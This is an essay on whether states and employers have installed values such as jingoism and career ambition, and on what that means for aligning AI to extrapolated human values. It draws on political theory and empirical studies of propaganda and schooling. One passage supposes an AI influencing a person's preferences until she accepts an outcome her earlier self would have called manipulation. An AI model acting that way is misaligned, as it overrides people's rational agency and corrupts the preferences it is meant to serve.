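# Installed and endorsed preferences: how powerful actors shape human values, and what an AI aligned to those values should do about it

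## The claim that powerful actors have shaped what people value

People take many of their values from others, such as parents, teachers, governments and employers, and some of those others gain from the values they pass on. A ruler gains from subjects who are eager to fight, for example, and an employer from staff who want promotion for more than the money. Political philosophers have long asked whether such influence has shaped what people value, and whether a value with that history deserves the same respect as any other. These questions have recently become practical in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, because such systems have to get those values from people as they are.

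In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts on the web forum LessWrong, the alignment writer Nora Ammann focused mostly on the future. She argued that AI systems will be more and more able to alter what people value, and that their designers must keep them from causing such changes illegitimately and from blocking legitimate ones. In a 2023 comment under the post on her third premise, a reader applied the worry to the past, writing that a lot of value change has already happened and that selfish, powerful actors caused much of it "for their ends rather than ours". The reader's most obvious example was jingoism, an aggressive national pride that favours war or domination over other nations, which power-hungry leaders often stir up. The subtler example was the value people place on career success. Money and joy in the work explain part of it, but the rest seemed to this reader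 to be an irrational desire that employers had installed.

Ammann agreed and said there are many examples, but she added that nobody steps outside their local ideological context. At most, a person can look for processes that occasionally run into its limits, and there is no reliable recipe for that, just as there is none for noticing one's own blind spot. In her view, people therefore judge the legitimacy of value change from inside a shared history that has already affected what they value and what they are able to know, not in "a theoretical vacuum". She granted that this sounds a bit hopeless, though she thought people should not be too troubled by worlds nobody could ever have reached.

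The comment is only a few sentences long and offers no evidence for either example, so it is better read as a hypothesis. It also contains an implicit argument, which is worth spelling out because its parts need very different kinds of support.

### Preferences, values and extrapolated values

A preference is a disposition to want or choose one thing over another. Someone who chooses tea over coffee has a preference, whatever the reason. A value is a lasting preference for something for its own sake, which the person also takes to be good. Someone who values honesty will point out a billing error in their own favour that nobody else would have noticed, and will think that others ought to do the same. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as derived from a person's values and reasons. If that is right, a person's choices are evidence of their values, but may be poor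 evidence.

An instrumental preference is a desire for something only as a means to something else, so it ends when the person stops believing the means will work. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, gives the example of a person who likes chocolates and wants a yellow box because they believe it contains some. When they learn that the box is empty, they stop wanting it but like chocolates as much as before.

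Both of the commenter's examples depend on this distinction. A citizen who supports a war only because the government says the neighbouring country is about to invade has an instrumental preference, and learning that no invasion is planned should be enough to end it. A citizen who wants the nation to dominate its neighbour whatever the neighbour intends has a value. Similarly, one employee may want a promotion to pay the mortgage, while another wants the title itself. The commenter sets aside money and enjoyment to isolate the wish for success for its own sake, but people may still want success for other things it can bring, such as security or a better choice of next job.

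Extrapolated values are what people would want under better conditions, such as more knowledge and longer reflection. Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains the idea with a friend who asks you for orange juice from a refrigerator that has lemonade but no orange juice. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice. Your reasoning starts from your friend's own tastes, and the new fact changes only which available drink suits them best.

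### The argument in four premises

Two more terms are needed. A preference is *installed* if another party caused it in order to serve that party's own ends. It is *endorsed* if its holder, after reflection, approves of having it. The argument then runs:

1. Human values can change.
2. Powerful actors have changed them for their own ends.
3. Preferences with that history have less authority than endorsed ones.
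4. An AI aligned to extrapolated human values starts from the values people have now.

Therefore such an AI must either inherit installed preferences along with all the others, or have grounds for treating them differently.

Premise 2 is empirical, so historians, economists and psychologists could find it true or false. Premise 3 is normative, and no amount of historical evidence can establish it. The commenter makes both claims in describing an irrational desire that employers installed. "Installed" describes where the desire came from, while "irrational" evaluates it, and someone could accept either claim without the other.

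### What each premise needs

Premise 1 requires that people sometimes change their values, not just find better means to the ones they have. Ammann argues for this mainly from what she calls open-endedness. Human minds are limited and nobody is born with a view of everything in the world, so people keep meeting situations on which they have no evaluative stance, and forming one changes their values. Childhood development gives further support, since a child who recoils from all violence could become a pacifist or could come to believe that peace depends on the state's monopoly of force, and the early feeling does not determine which. She also draws on the philosophers L. A. Paul, on experiences such as becoming a parent that transform people in ways they could not foresee, and Agnes Callard, on aspiration, in which a person works towards caring about something before fully grasping why it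 is worth caring about.

One could object that people's deepest values never change, and that every apparent change is a new way to reach an old end. In Ammann's example, Garry comes to love poetry, and the objector says he has merely discovered another source of pleasure. Ammann answers that one can posit a deeper value behind any change, and that doing so doesn't help predict whether Garry will come to like jazz. This is a good answer to the claim that *no* value ever changes, but it doesn't show whether a value or only a belief about means has changed in a particular case. A reader of the post proposed polling people at various ages to find out, but a person's answers can also change because their beliefs did. Still, premise 1 requires only that some values change, and it is hard to see how that could be false.

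Premise 2 also requires that an actor's conduct made a difference to what people value, and that the actor was pursuing its own ends. Showing that the actor benefits is not enough, because people can benefit from attitudes they did not help create. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the political scientist Ronald Inglehart for one rival cause, how secure people's formative years were. On his account, scarcity favours conformity and security, while stability leaves more room for autonomy and self-expression. This supports premise 1 but makes premise 2 harder to show. For example, a company may benefit from its staff's conformity even though hardship made them conformist long before it hired them.

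*Position* (2026), a workshop paper on what AI should be aligned to, describes another, much older rival cause of human values: evolutionary and cultural pressures that favoured short-term survival and tribal cohesion. If so, people's readiness to side with their own group against outsiders predates every leader who has exploited it. The commenter partly concedes this by writing of fanning a fire, which implies that the fire was already burning. Leaders might strengthen an existing disposition, direct it at a particular enemy, or create one from nothing. Each of these claims is stronger than the one before and needs different evidence. The charge that employers installed the desire is of the last and strongest kind.

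An apparent change in values may be only a change in behavior. Ammann excludes pretended change, such as when a person at gunpoint does as they are told but still values what they valued before. Because people may be pretending, a crowd's cheering under a dictatorship is weak evidence of jingoism, and an applicant's professed passion for a firm at a job interview is weak evidence that they feel it.

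The "authority" in premise 3 is the weight a preference should have when a person or system makes decisions on someone else's behalf. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) raises the question of which preferences have authority when an AI has influenced them. Suppose a system influences Alice until she is content with an outcome that her earlier self would have found horrifying and attributed to manipulation. Whether the system is aligned with her depends on whether her earlier or later preferences have authority. The answer would depend on the same thing if a ministry of education had influenced her.

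Some recent work on alignment accepts a position close to premise 3. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI should ideally follow, from illegitimate ones, which its designers might want to ignore. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence for alignment but not as its final standard, partly because people may have adapted them to oppressive conditions. But a defender of premise 3 still has to say which feature lowers a preference's authority. Candidates include the influencer's motive, which is what makes a preference installed, and the method of influence. Manipulation, in the usual sense, works by deceiving people or going around their capacity to weigh reasons. Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude similarly defines it as influencing people through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational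 agency".

An actor's motive does not determine their method. A general who wins recruits with accurate facts and sound arguments serves his own ends without manipulating anyone, while a father who keeps his daughter away from the river with a story about a monster manipulates her for her own good. Judged by motive, the recruits' new loyalty is suspect and the girl's caution is fine. Judging by method reverses both conclusions. Ammann's own test of legitimacy is how far a person determined the change for themselves, which puts more weight on method.

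Another problem with Premise 3 is that its two classes overlap. Suppose a lawyer knows that her firm cultivated her ambition for its own profit, thinks it over, and is glad to have it. Her ambition is both installed and endorsed, so ranking endorsed preferences above installed ones does not settle how to treat it. Ambitious people who have reflected on their ambition are not rare. Ammann's reply makes the case harder, because the lawyer reflects using her other values, which the firm may also have helped shape.

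Premise 4 describes a family of proposals, the best known of which is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an advanced AI act on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree on. Arbital names the people still alive as "a simple and obvious extrapolation base", largely for political reasons. Living people take part in deciding whether to build such an AI and can withdraw their support, whereas the dead cannot complain. The living can also always choose to give the dead a say if, on reflection, they think it just.

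The companion theory of what "right" means, LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition*, likewise starts with everything people currently value and asks which valid arguments would change the list. It includes a thought experiment about a pill that makes you want to kill people. Imagining that you have swallowed the pill does not make killing right, because the mind you actually have sets the standard. This is a sensible guard against imagined alterations, but it does much less about those that have already happened. If someone slipped you the pill years ago, the mind you actually have is the altered one, and the extrapolation starts from it. A forty-year-old whom the state taught at school to despise a neighbouring people would be in roughly that position.

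Even if premise 4 is true, the argument needs an assumption that the four premises leave out: that the preferences people start with affect what they conclude after learning more and reflecting longer. If people reached the same conclusions wherever they began, it would not matter that some had begun with installed preferences.

Nobody has built an AI that extrapolates volition, and Arbital warns against trying it on a first attempt at machine intelligence. The difficulty is more direct for methods that developers already use, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This method relies only on present preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that a standard of satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect human agency from systems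 that gain compliance by shaping what people want. The standard also cannot distinguish preferences that an employer shaped twenty years ago from other preferences, since both reach the training process as ratings.

### Inheriting installed preferences or discounting them

Arbital gives an example of what plain inheritance could mean. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and programmed in their own values, it suggests, they would have programmed in glorious death in combat. Extrapolation is supposed to prevent this, and its defenders could reject the choice that the argument offers. On their view, the AI does not need to sort preferences by origin. It applies the same added facts, arguments and self-knowledge to every preference, and those that depended on ignorance or deception drop out. Arbital's example is a person who wants revenge on the Capulet family but could be dissuaded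 by a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. This is probably the best reply to the argument as it stands, but it depends on whether installed preferences behave like the wish for revenge. A value that someone has held since childhood and built a life around might not.

The alternative is to discount installed preferences because of where they came from. The AI, or its designers, would have to identify those preferences and justify the discount by a standard that does not come from the same history. The discount would also have to be narrow. *Position* concludes that developers should not align AI to aggregated human preferences at all, because the pressures that formed those preferences fit large technological societies so badly. But every preference has causes that its holder did not choose, including the preference for peace over war and whatever moves someone to object to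 jingoism. If an unchosen cause were enough to lower a preference's authority, all preferences would lose authority equally, and the AI would be no better able to tell the jingoist's values from anyone else's.

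## What it means for a value to be installed

If every preference that someone else caused for their own ends counts as installed, the term covers too much to test the claim about jingoism and careers. A shopper who wants a vitamin pill because its maker lied about what it does has an installed preference, but she will lose it when she learns of the lie, and few people would say that the company had changed her values. An installed *value* has to meet four conditions:

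1. An actor caused the preference.
2. The actor did so for its own ends.
3. The person holds the preference for its own sake.
4. The preference persists when the pressure or reward behind it stops.

Suppose a military academy needs officers who will volunteer for dangerous postings. It promotes the cadets who do, and its instructors mock the rest. Tomas arrives with no interest in military honour. Twenty years after he leaves the army, with nobody to impress and no pension at stake, he still admires men who seek out danger and looks down on men who avoid it. If the academy's methods gave him this attitude, the academy installed a value in him.

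Saying that the academy caused the value implies something about what would have happened without the academy. The political theorist Steven Lukes, in *Power* (1974, expanded in 2005), argues more generally that if one party exercised power over another, the other would otherwise have thought, wanted or done something different. He adds that two causes may each be sufficient, which complicates this test. If Tomas's father, a retired general, would have taught him the same contempt anyway, the academy did enough to produce the value but made no difference to the result. This may be common with national values, because children often hear the same thing from teachers, parents and newspapers. A study of only one of those sources could then find no effect, even though together they had a large one.

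An actor can pursue its own ends without harming anyone. Lukes is mainly interested in domination, which works against people's interests, and his critics replied that an outside observer then has to decide what those interests are. The four conditions avoid that problem because they don't require harm. The academy would have installed Tomas's sense of honour even if it made his life better.

The fourth condition, persistence, is meant to exclude preferences that end along with the threat or the salary. Many values fade without upkeep, and the condition is not meant to exclude a faith that weakens over ten years without sermons. Lukes quotes the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who observed that a church keeps its faithful by endlessly repeating its case, and that the Church suffered incalculable losses when the French Revolution interrupted its contact with them. Those who drifted away may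 have believed sincerely until then.

### What people mistake for installation

Propaganda often changes people's beliefs without changing their values. In those cases, correcting the beliefs should undo the effect. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* tested this and found that people held fewer false beliefs after the corrections, but their views about the war stayed the same. An underlying value may explain this, but the views may instead have depended on other beliefs that the corrections didn't address, or people may have accepted the falsehoods because they had already taken a side. A lie can also create a value that persists after the lie is exposed. A boy who learned to hate the neighbouring country because of an invented massacre may go on hating it after he finds out that the massacre never happened.

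Other people only say that they have changed their minds. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term *preference falsification* in 1987 for misrepresenting what one wants under perceived public pressure. This goes further than keeping quiet, because the person acts out a preference they do not have. According to Kuran, citizens in communist Eastern Europe who wanted to prove their loyalty joined in vilifying dissidents they privately admired, which made open opposition more dangerous for everyone else.

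Researchers can measure falsification to some extent. After several polls had put Russian support for the war in Ukraine as high as 80 percent, Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, examined whether people were afraid to give their true opinions. Their study, *Solid support or secret dissent* (2022), ran a list experiment on an online sample of 3,000 Russians. In a list experiment, half the respondents see a list of harmless items, and the other half see the same list plus a sensitive one, such as support for the war. Respondents report only how many items they agree with, so they need not reveal their view of any single item. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive item. Support for the war was still high, but lower than when people were asked directly, which suggested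 that a significant share were hiding their real views. However, adding an item can lower the counts people give even when they have nothing to hide, which makes falsification look more common than it is. Researchers can check for this by adding a harmless placebo item instead of the sensitive one.

Using an existing drive is also different from installing a new one. A recruiting sergeant who promises a village boy that everyone will admire him in uniform is using the boy's existing wish for admiration. If the boy later becomes a famous footballer and forgets the regiment, he never valued soldiering for its own sake, but if he misses it despite the fame, the sergeant or the army may have given him a new value.

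Finally, an institution can produce values that nobody intended. Schools rank pupils so that universities can choose among them, and some pupils come to care about rank itself. Preference falsification can have the same result over a longer period. Kuran argues that when parents hide their objections to a regime just to stay out of trouble, their children grow up without hearing any objections and may come to support it sincerely.

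Lukes would still count many unintended effects as exercises of power, if the powerful could have found out what they were doing. He thinks a drug company has power over customers it poisons through avoidable ignorance, but that cigarette companies had no such power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. Requiring that an actor shaped a preference for its own ends is stricter, because the actor must have had a purpose. But an actor can acquire that purpose later. If a headteacher notices that ranking makes pupils easier to control and keeps it for that reason, the by-product becomes installation, at least for pupils who arrive afterwards.

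### Whether the powerful shape wants or only what people say

The idea that power can shape what people want comes from a dispute among political scientists. In the 1960s Robert Dahl and his colleagues studied power by recording who won open disagreements over public decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that the powerful can also keep a grievance off the agenda, so that no open disagreement takes place. Lukes thought both approaches missed the most effective kind of power, which keeps grievances from forming by shaping what people perceive, believe and prefer. He meant ordinary means, such as control of information, the mass media and upbringing. His later chapters cite John Stuart Mill, who wrote that Victorian men wanted women's sentiments as well as their obedience, and used the whole force of education to get them.

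James Scott, in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), doubted that this happens much. He studied slaves, serfs, untouchables and other people living under open coercion, and concluded that they mostly pretended to agree with their masters, a performance he called the public transcript. He used the term hidden transcript for what they said among themselves, in slave quarters and taverns, where they mocked their masters, complained and talked about their hopes of trading places with them.

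Scott distinguished two versions of the view he was rejecting. In the thick version, subordinate people actively believe in the values that justify their position. In the thin version, they only think that their position is natural and inevitable. He argued against the thin version by pointing out that slave and peasant uprisings have been fairly frequent and have almost always failed. If the rebels misjudged their prospects, they were too hopeful, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rulers had convinced them that change was impossible.

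Lukes accepted much of the evidence but thought Scott had looked where sincere agreement was least likely. Scott himself suggested that strong coercion works against sincere agreement, because people who obey under a serious threat need no other reason to obey. He allowed that subordinates may still come to accept the arrangement if they have a prospect of rising within it, or if they have no place at all to speak freely. The prospect of rising matters for the career case, since many firms offer it to their staff. Lukes also argued that the same person may both pretend and believe. In a later interview with The Conversation, *When the revolution becomes the state it becomes my enemy again*, Scott said that his division between dominant and dominated people was too simple, and that there are hidden transcripts in every layer of a group.

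To decide between them in a particular case, Lukes recommends looking at what people do when power relaxes, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, and at whether they take opportunities to escape. In India, for example, Untouchables converted in large numbers to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, which promised equality, even though the caste system may look like a consensus. He takes this to support the claim that lower castes had internalized their status because of power. It supports Scott at least as well, since people who leave at the first opportunity may not have internalized their status at all.

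We therefore need evidence of what people said in private before their release, as well as how they behaved after it. If they complained to friends under the old regime and abandoned its values the week it fell, they had been pretending. If they defended those values among friends, and still do when nobody can reward or punish them, the values are probably their own, though this doesn't show who caused them. Kuran's evidence on caste suggests a mixture. Many ethnographers report that low-ranked Indians admitted to close friends that they doubted karma, the doctrine that justified their rank, yet belief in it was also common. It seems unwise, then, to assume either pretence or belief by default. Scott makes a strong case for pretence under slavery and serfdom, but he has much less evidence about schools and offices, where the threats are milder and the rewards are real.

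### Benefit is not proof of cause

People may sincerely hold a lasting value that benefits others, even if those others did nothing to bring it about. *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), by the social theorist Jon Elster, accuses Marxist writers of relying on functional explanations, which explain something by its useful consequences, and proposes game theory instead. For example, a functional explanation might claim that workers are ambitious *because* their ambition is good for employers. But the employers' profit comes after the ambition, so it cannot by itself explain why the workers are ambitious.

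Elster applied the objection to Lukes's claim that the powerful shape people's wants, which he said could mean two things. If it means that resignation persists because it benefits rulers, Lukes needs to explain the feedback through which the benefit sustains the resignation. If it means that rulers produce resignation deliberately, Elster found that implausible, because he thought such states of mind can arise only as by-products and that trying to produce them is self-defeating.

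Elster's second point seems too strong. A comedian can deliberately make a man laugh, even though the man cannot make himself laugh by deciding to. Elster is more convincing about attempts that people can see through, since a recruit who recognizes that a poster is meant to make him love war may discount it. Lukes replied that he saw no reason why manipulation could not produce resignation, though he agreed that anyone who alleges it needs evidence.

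Elster's demand for a feedback mechanism is fair, and functional explanations can sometimes meet it. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, quoted in the University of Wisconsin's *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), regarded functional explanations as a special kind of causal explanation, which researchers can test like any other as long as some process leads from the effect back to the structure that produces it. Suppose a few firms happen to hold lavish promotion ceremonies, their staff become more ambitious and work harder, and rivals copy whatever successful firms do. The benefit would then help explain why the ceremonies spread. But if the managers copy without knowing how the ceremonies affect people, the ambition is still a by-product, and the feedback mechanism meets Elster's demand without showing that anyone installed the ambition.

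To show that a value was installed, a researcher needs three kinds of evidence. The first is evidence of intent, such as a ministry memo or a company's training plan that names the attitude it is supposed to produce. The second is a mechanism connecting what the actor did to what people came to want, and the third is a comparison group of similar people whom the actor did not reach. Evidence of intent isn't enough by itself because propaganda can fail. The other two can show that a school changed its pupils, but not that anyone meant it to.

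Lukes's favourite example of good evidence is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution. Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring cities in Indiana that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, while Gary waited until 1962. Crenson argued that US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, so its reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from coming up. Company executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing. Crenson also analysed interviews with leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended to get less political attention where industry had a reputation for power.

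This comparison is strong, but it doesn't show that a value was installed. Crenson gives more evidence of the company's inaction than of any plan, and that inaction mostly held back action on a preference residents presumably already had, since hardly anyone wants to breathe poisonous air. That preference also made it easy to say what Gary would have done otherwise. It is much harder to say how much a person would care about national glory or a job title if nobody had encouraged it. Studies of propaganda, schooling and pay can sometimes supply a comparison group, but rarely such an obvious baseline.

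### One citizen's support for a war

Ilse is a hypothetical citizen of a country that has invaded its neighbour. When a pollster calls and asks how strongly she supports the war, she says nine out of ten. In a survey she trusts to be anonymous, she says seven. She then learns that the border raids that supposedly started the war never happened, and her answer drops to three.

On these numbers, fear accounts for two points of her support and the false belief for four. The remaining three reflect a wish for her country to dominate its neighbour, even when the neighbour is no threat and nobody is listening. Only these three points might reflect an installed value. The government may well be to blame for the other six, but they disappear once she is no longer afraid and no longer believes the lie.

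The order of the steps matters. If Ilse had learned the truth about the raids while she was still afraid, she might have gone on telling the pollster nine, and the false belief would have seemed to make no difference. Three is an upper limit on her intrinsic wish, because she may have other reasons that nobody has tested. For example, she may expect victory to make grain cheaper. If her support would fall on hearing that the price will stay the same, that part of it is instrumental too.

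Suppose instead that Ilse still wants her country to dominate the neighbour ten years after the government has fallen. Her wish is then a value that has outlasted the pressure, but it may have come from her grandfather's war stories, which he was telling long before this government took office. The other obvious source is a history course that the ministry of education introduced when she was nine. The ministry's archives might contain a plan to prepare pupils for the war. The best way to test the course's effect would be to compare Ilse with women from the same district and similar families who left school just before it began. If they are much less interested in dominating the neighbour, the course probably caused at least part of her wish. If they want it as much as she does, the ministry probably failed to change her, even though it tried and the government gained from what she wanted.

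## How far leaders and states create jingoism

The word *jingoism* comes from a music-hall song. In 1877 and 1878 Russia was at war with the Ottoman Empire and close to capturing Constantinople, which would have given the Russian navy free passage from the Black Sea to the Mediterranean. British audiences were singing a song by G. W. Hunt that G. H. MacDermott had made popular. In the chorus they sang that they didn't want to fight, "but by Jingo if we do" they had the ships, the men and the money. "By Jingo" was a polite substitute for "by Jesus". In March 1878 the radical George Holyoake turned the oath into a political label in a letter to the *Daily News*.

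Hunt and MacDermott depended on paying audiences, so the song's success shows that many people enjoyed the sentiment, but not whether they got it from politicians and newspapers. The same question came up about the Boer War, which Britain fought in South Africa from 1899 to 1902.

In *The Psychology of Jingoism* (1901), J. A. Hobson, an economist who had reported from South Africa for the *Manchester Guardian*, described jingoism as an inverted patriotism, in which love of one's own nation turns into hatred of another. He put most of the blame on newspapers, which he thought served South African mining interests, and argued that music halls and churches spread the same message. Hobson opposed the Boer War, and much of his evidence came from what newspapers printed and how crowds behaved. This evidence is much better at showing what people heard than how many of them agreed.

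The historian Richard Price looked for this enthusiasm among workers in *An Imperial War and the British Working Class* (1972) and found little of it. Working men's clubs showed no great interest in the war, and he argued that many working-class men volunteered because they needed work. Clerks and other lower-middle-class men were more conspicuous in the patriotic crowds. If Price is right, Hobson mistook the loudest people for the whole country, though the newspapers may still have made the clerks jingoistic. Price's argument also suggests that enlistment is a poor measure of jingoism, since a man who joins up for the wages may not want his country to dominate anyone.

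### Why a politician would spread hatred

Politicians can benefit from a hatred they don't share. In *The Political Economy of Hatred* (2004), the economist Edward Glaeser models when politicians will spread stories about the crimes of an out-group, such as a minority or a foreign people, and when voters will believe them. He defines hatred as a willingness to pay to harm members of another group, and doubts that it has much to do with past injuries. In 2002, 34 percent of French people viewed the United States unfavourably but only 27 percent of Vietnamese did, although the United States had fought a long war in Vietnam.

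In the model, an out-group is dangerous with probability $\theta$. If it is dangerous, everyone hears a warning. If it is harmless, people hear a warning only when a politician invents one, which happens with probability $\varphi$. A listener can't tell a true warning from an invented one without investigating. After hearing a warning, she should therefore believe that the group is dangerous with probability

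$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+\varphi(1-\theta)}.$$

Suppose that 20 out-groups in every 100 are dangerous, and that politicians invent warnings about a quarter of the other 80. People then hear 20 true warnings and 20 false ones, so each warning has a 50 percent chance of being true. Suppose also that avoiding the group costs a listener £40 a year, and that she thinks the danger is serious enough to justify this unless she learns otherwise. Investigating would save her £40 if the warning is false and nothing if it is true, so it is worth £20 to her on average. She won't investigate if she values the time and trouble it would take at more than £20. Investigating is worth £500 to a shopkeeper who would lose £1,000 of trade by avoiding the same people.

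The listener also ignores the election when deciding what to believe. If thousands of people vote on a false story, the result may be terrible, but her own vote won't decide it, so she gains nothing at the ballot box from knowing the truth. Even people who reason perfectly well therefore lose little by believing lies.

Politicians supply hateful stories about an out-group when their own policies would hurt that group more than their opponents' policies would. In Glaeser's analysis of taxes, opponents of redistribution gain from hatred of a poor minority, because voters who fear the minority don't want it to have more money, while supporters gain from hatred of a rich one. Stories about a poor minority change only the votes of middle-income people, since the very rich oppose redistribution anyway and the very poor always support it.

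Glaeser's main example is the American South. In the 1880s and 1890s, the Populists proposed redistribution that would have helped poor black people, and some of them sought black votes. Their opponents responded with stories of black crime. Glaeser argues that racial demagoguery declined after left-wing Southern politicians also adopted segregation, because the issue no longer set the parties apart. The timing fits his model, but he is explaining events he already knew about, which is a weaker test than a prediction.

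His Middle Eastern example is closer to jingoism because the out-group is a foreign nation. Islamic fundamentalists there compete with rulers and liberals who favour closer ties with the United States, so hatred of Americans helps the fundamentalists. Few of their listeners have any practical reason to learn what Americans are like, and most British voters in 1878 had just as little reason to learn about Russians.

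Glaeser treats hatred as a belief that the out-group is dangerous, and people in the model who investigate and find the story false stop hating. Their hostility is therefore an instrumental preference, like support for a war that rests on an invented border raid. He also takes group membership as given. So the model explains how politicians could change votes and beliefs, but not how anyone comes to value domination for its own sake. Glaeser stresses how quickly hatreds come and go. Hatred between the French and the Germans was an ordinary part of European life before 1945 and has since disappeared. That would be surprising if the two governments had given their citizens a lasting value.

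Some survey evidence fits the idea that hatred depends on how hard it is for people to check what they are told. In American surveys between 1972 and 1998, fewer than 7 percent of white respondents with a college degree wanted to ban interracial marriage, compared with more than 37 percent of those with a high-school education or less. However, Glaeser points out that educated people may only have learned not to express racist views in public, which would be another case of preference falsification.

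### Radio and votes

The best evidence on whether broadcasts change how people vote comes from Germany. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas with more and less access to radio. While the democratic governments of the Weimar Republic broadcast political news favourable to themselves, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with more access. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the stations began to broadcast for the Nazis, and by the last competitive election, in March, radio was helping them win votes.

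This reversal makes the study convincing. Areas with good radio access differed from other areas in many ways that could have affected Nazi support, but most of those differences could not have reversed in the few weeks when the programmes switched sides. The speed of the change is also evidence against treating the votes as a measure of values. People whose votes depend on who controls the radio this month may have changed their beliefs about the parties, or their guess about who will win, but not what they ultimately care about.

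Broadcasts can also produce nationalism that nobody planned. Dellavigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism*, studied Croatian villages that could pick up Serbian public radio, a decade after Croats and Serbs had fought each other. The stations were broadcasting to Serbs in Serbia, but many Croats within range listened too, mostly to the non-political programmes. In villages with reception, extreme Croatian nationalist parties won more votes and anti-Serb graffiti were more common than in villages without it.

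Villages that could receive Serbian radio might also differ in other ways, such as how near they are to the border. The researchers therefore also ran a laboratory experiment, which confirmed that hearing Serbian radio made Croats more hostile to Serbs. This makes it much more likely that the radio caused the hostility in the villages. But the experiment is little evidence of how long the hostility lasts, and the villagers could keep listening, so nobody knows whether they would become less hostile if they lost the signal.

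Croatian nationalist politicians gained votes from these broadcasts but did not make them, and the broadcasters presumably did not want to help Croatian nationalists. Someone who saw only the graffiti and the election results might well have concluded that the nationalist parties had stirred up the villages. This is a real example of Jon Elster's objection that benefiting from something does not show that you caused it.

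### Schools

Schools teach children for years, starting before most of them have formed any view of other nations, so if states can install values at all, we would expect to see it there. The most ambitious attempt that researchers have measured is Nazi Germany's. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) tested whether people who had grown up under the Nazis were still more antisemitic than other Germans half a century after the regime fell. They used national survey data from 1996 and 2006, covering about 5,300 respondents with German parents and grandparents in 264 towns and cities.

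The survey asked seven questions about Jews, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Voigtländer and Voth called someone a committed antisemite if they scored 6 or 7 on three of them, which asked whether Jews have too much influence in the world, are partly responsible for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims for money. About 4 percent of Germans met this standard. Among those born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, the share was about 10 percent, more than double that among people born in the 1920s or the 1940s.

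Older people may hold harsher views for reasons unrelated to Nazi schooling, so the comparison with Germans of the 1970s generation could mislead. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, the researchers found that the 1930s group was 5.8 percentage points more likely than everyone else to be committed antisemites. The gap fell to 3.9 points when they compared the group only with other people born before 1950. Age, or something that goes with it, may explain the 1.9-point drop, but most of the gap remains.

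The results for people born in the 1920s are harder for the study to explain. They also spent much of their childhood under the regime, and their average views of Jews were worse than those of other generations. But the men among them were no more likely than other men to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in it. As evidence, they show that fewer men of that age survived in places with a record of antisemitic violence, and that women born in the 1920s do show the expected effect. This explanation seems reasonable, though the researchers needed it because their simple prediction had failed.

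It is hard to say which part of the upbringing produced the effect. The regime taught racial doctrine in every school subject and through radio and film. It also made the Hitler Youth compulsory, and the organisation's official handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to race. The effect on young people was no larger in cities with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members per head, so Voigtländer and Voth infer that schools and youth organisations mattered most. They had to argue by elimination because schools and the Hitler Youth reached children everywhere, leaving no similar group of German children who grew up in those years without them.

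The lack of such a group also leaves other explanations open. Children of the 1930s lived through bombing, the loss of fathers and defeat, and some may have blamed Jews for it. They may also be franker with interviewers. Antisemitism became much less respectable after 1945, and if younger Germans hide it more often than older ones do, that would explain part of the gap between generations. Neither explanation seems likely to account for the whole gap, but the true effect of the schooling could be smaller than the figures suggest.

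China's textbook reform offers a cleaner comparison because provinces introduced the new textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses these differences in timing. Suppose one province switches in 2006 and its neighbour does not. If the students who start in 2006 trust officials more than those who started in 2005, but only in the province that switched, the textbooks are the likely reason. Anything that happened nationwide in 2006 should have affected students in both provinces.

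The evidence of intent is unusually direct. *Curriculum and ideology*, the researchers' summary of their work on VoxEU, explains that the Ministry of Education and the State Council had set out the aims of the reform in official documents. The team matched these aims to changes in the textbooks and in the framework for the university entrance exam, then surveyed students and found that their attitudes had often changed in the intended direction. The economist Chris Blattman quotes the main results on his blog. Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, were more sceptical of free markets, and had different views about democracy and political participation. Evidence that they also behaved differently was mixed.

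According to an earlier draft by Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2014), also called *Curriculum and Ideology*, the sample was 2,000 students at Peking University. These students are among the best exam-takers in China, and they had recently sat an exam on this material. Some may have absorbed the official view, while others may have given an interviewer the answer that had earned them marks. The results also concern their own government and economy more than any foreign country. The study is good evidence that a state can deliberately change what students believe, or at least what they say, but they were surveyed soon after the lessons, so it does not show what they will value decades later.

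Blattman remarked that China was only refining something American and European governments had done for decades or longer. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues for a similar view using historical evidence. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), she found that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars. Chile's central government responded to the civil war of 1859 by building up schools in the provinces that had rebelled. She argues that it hoped to teach the rebels' children obedience and respect for authority, rather than to offer the rebels a concession.

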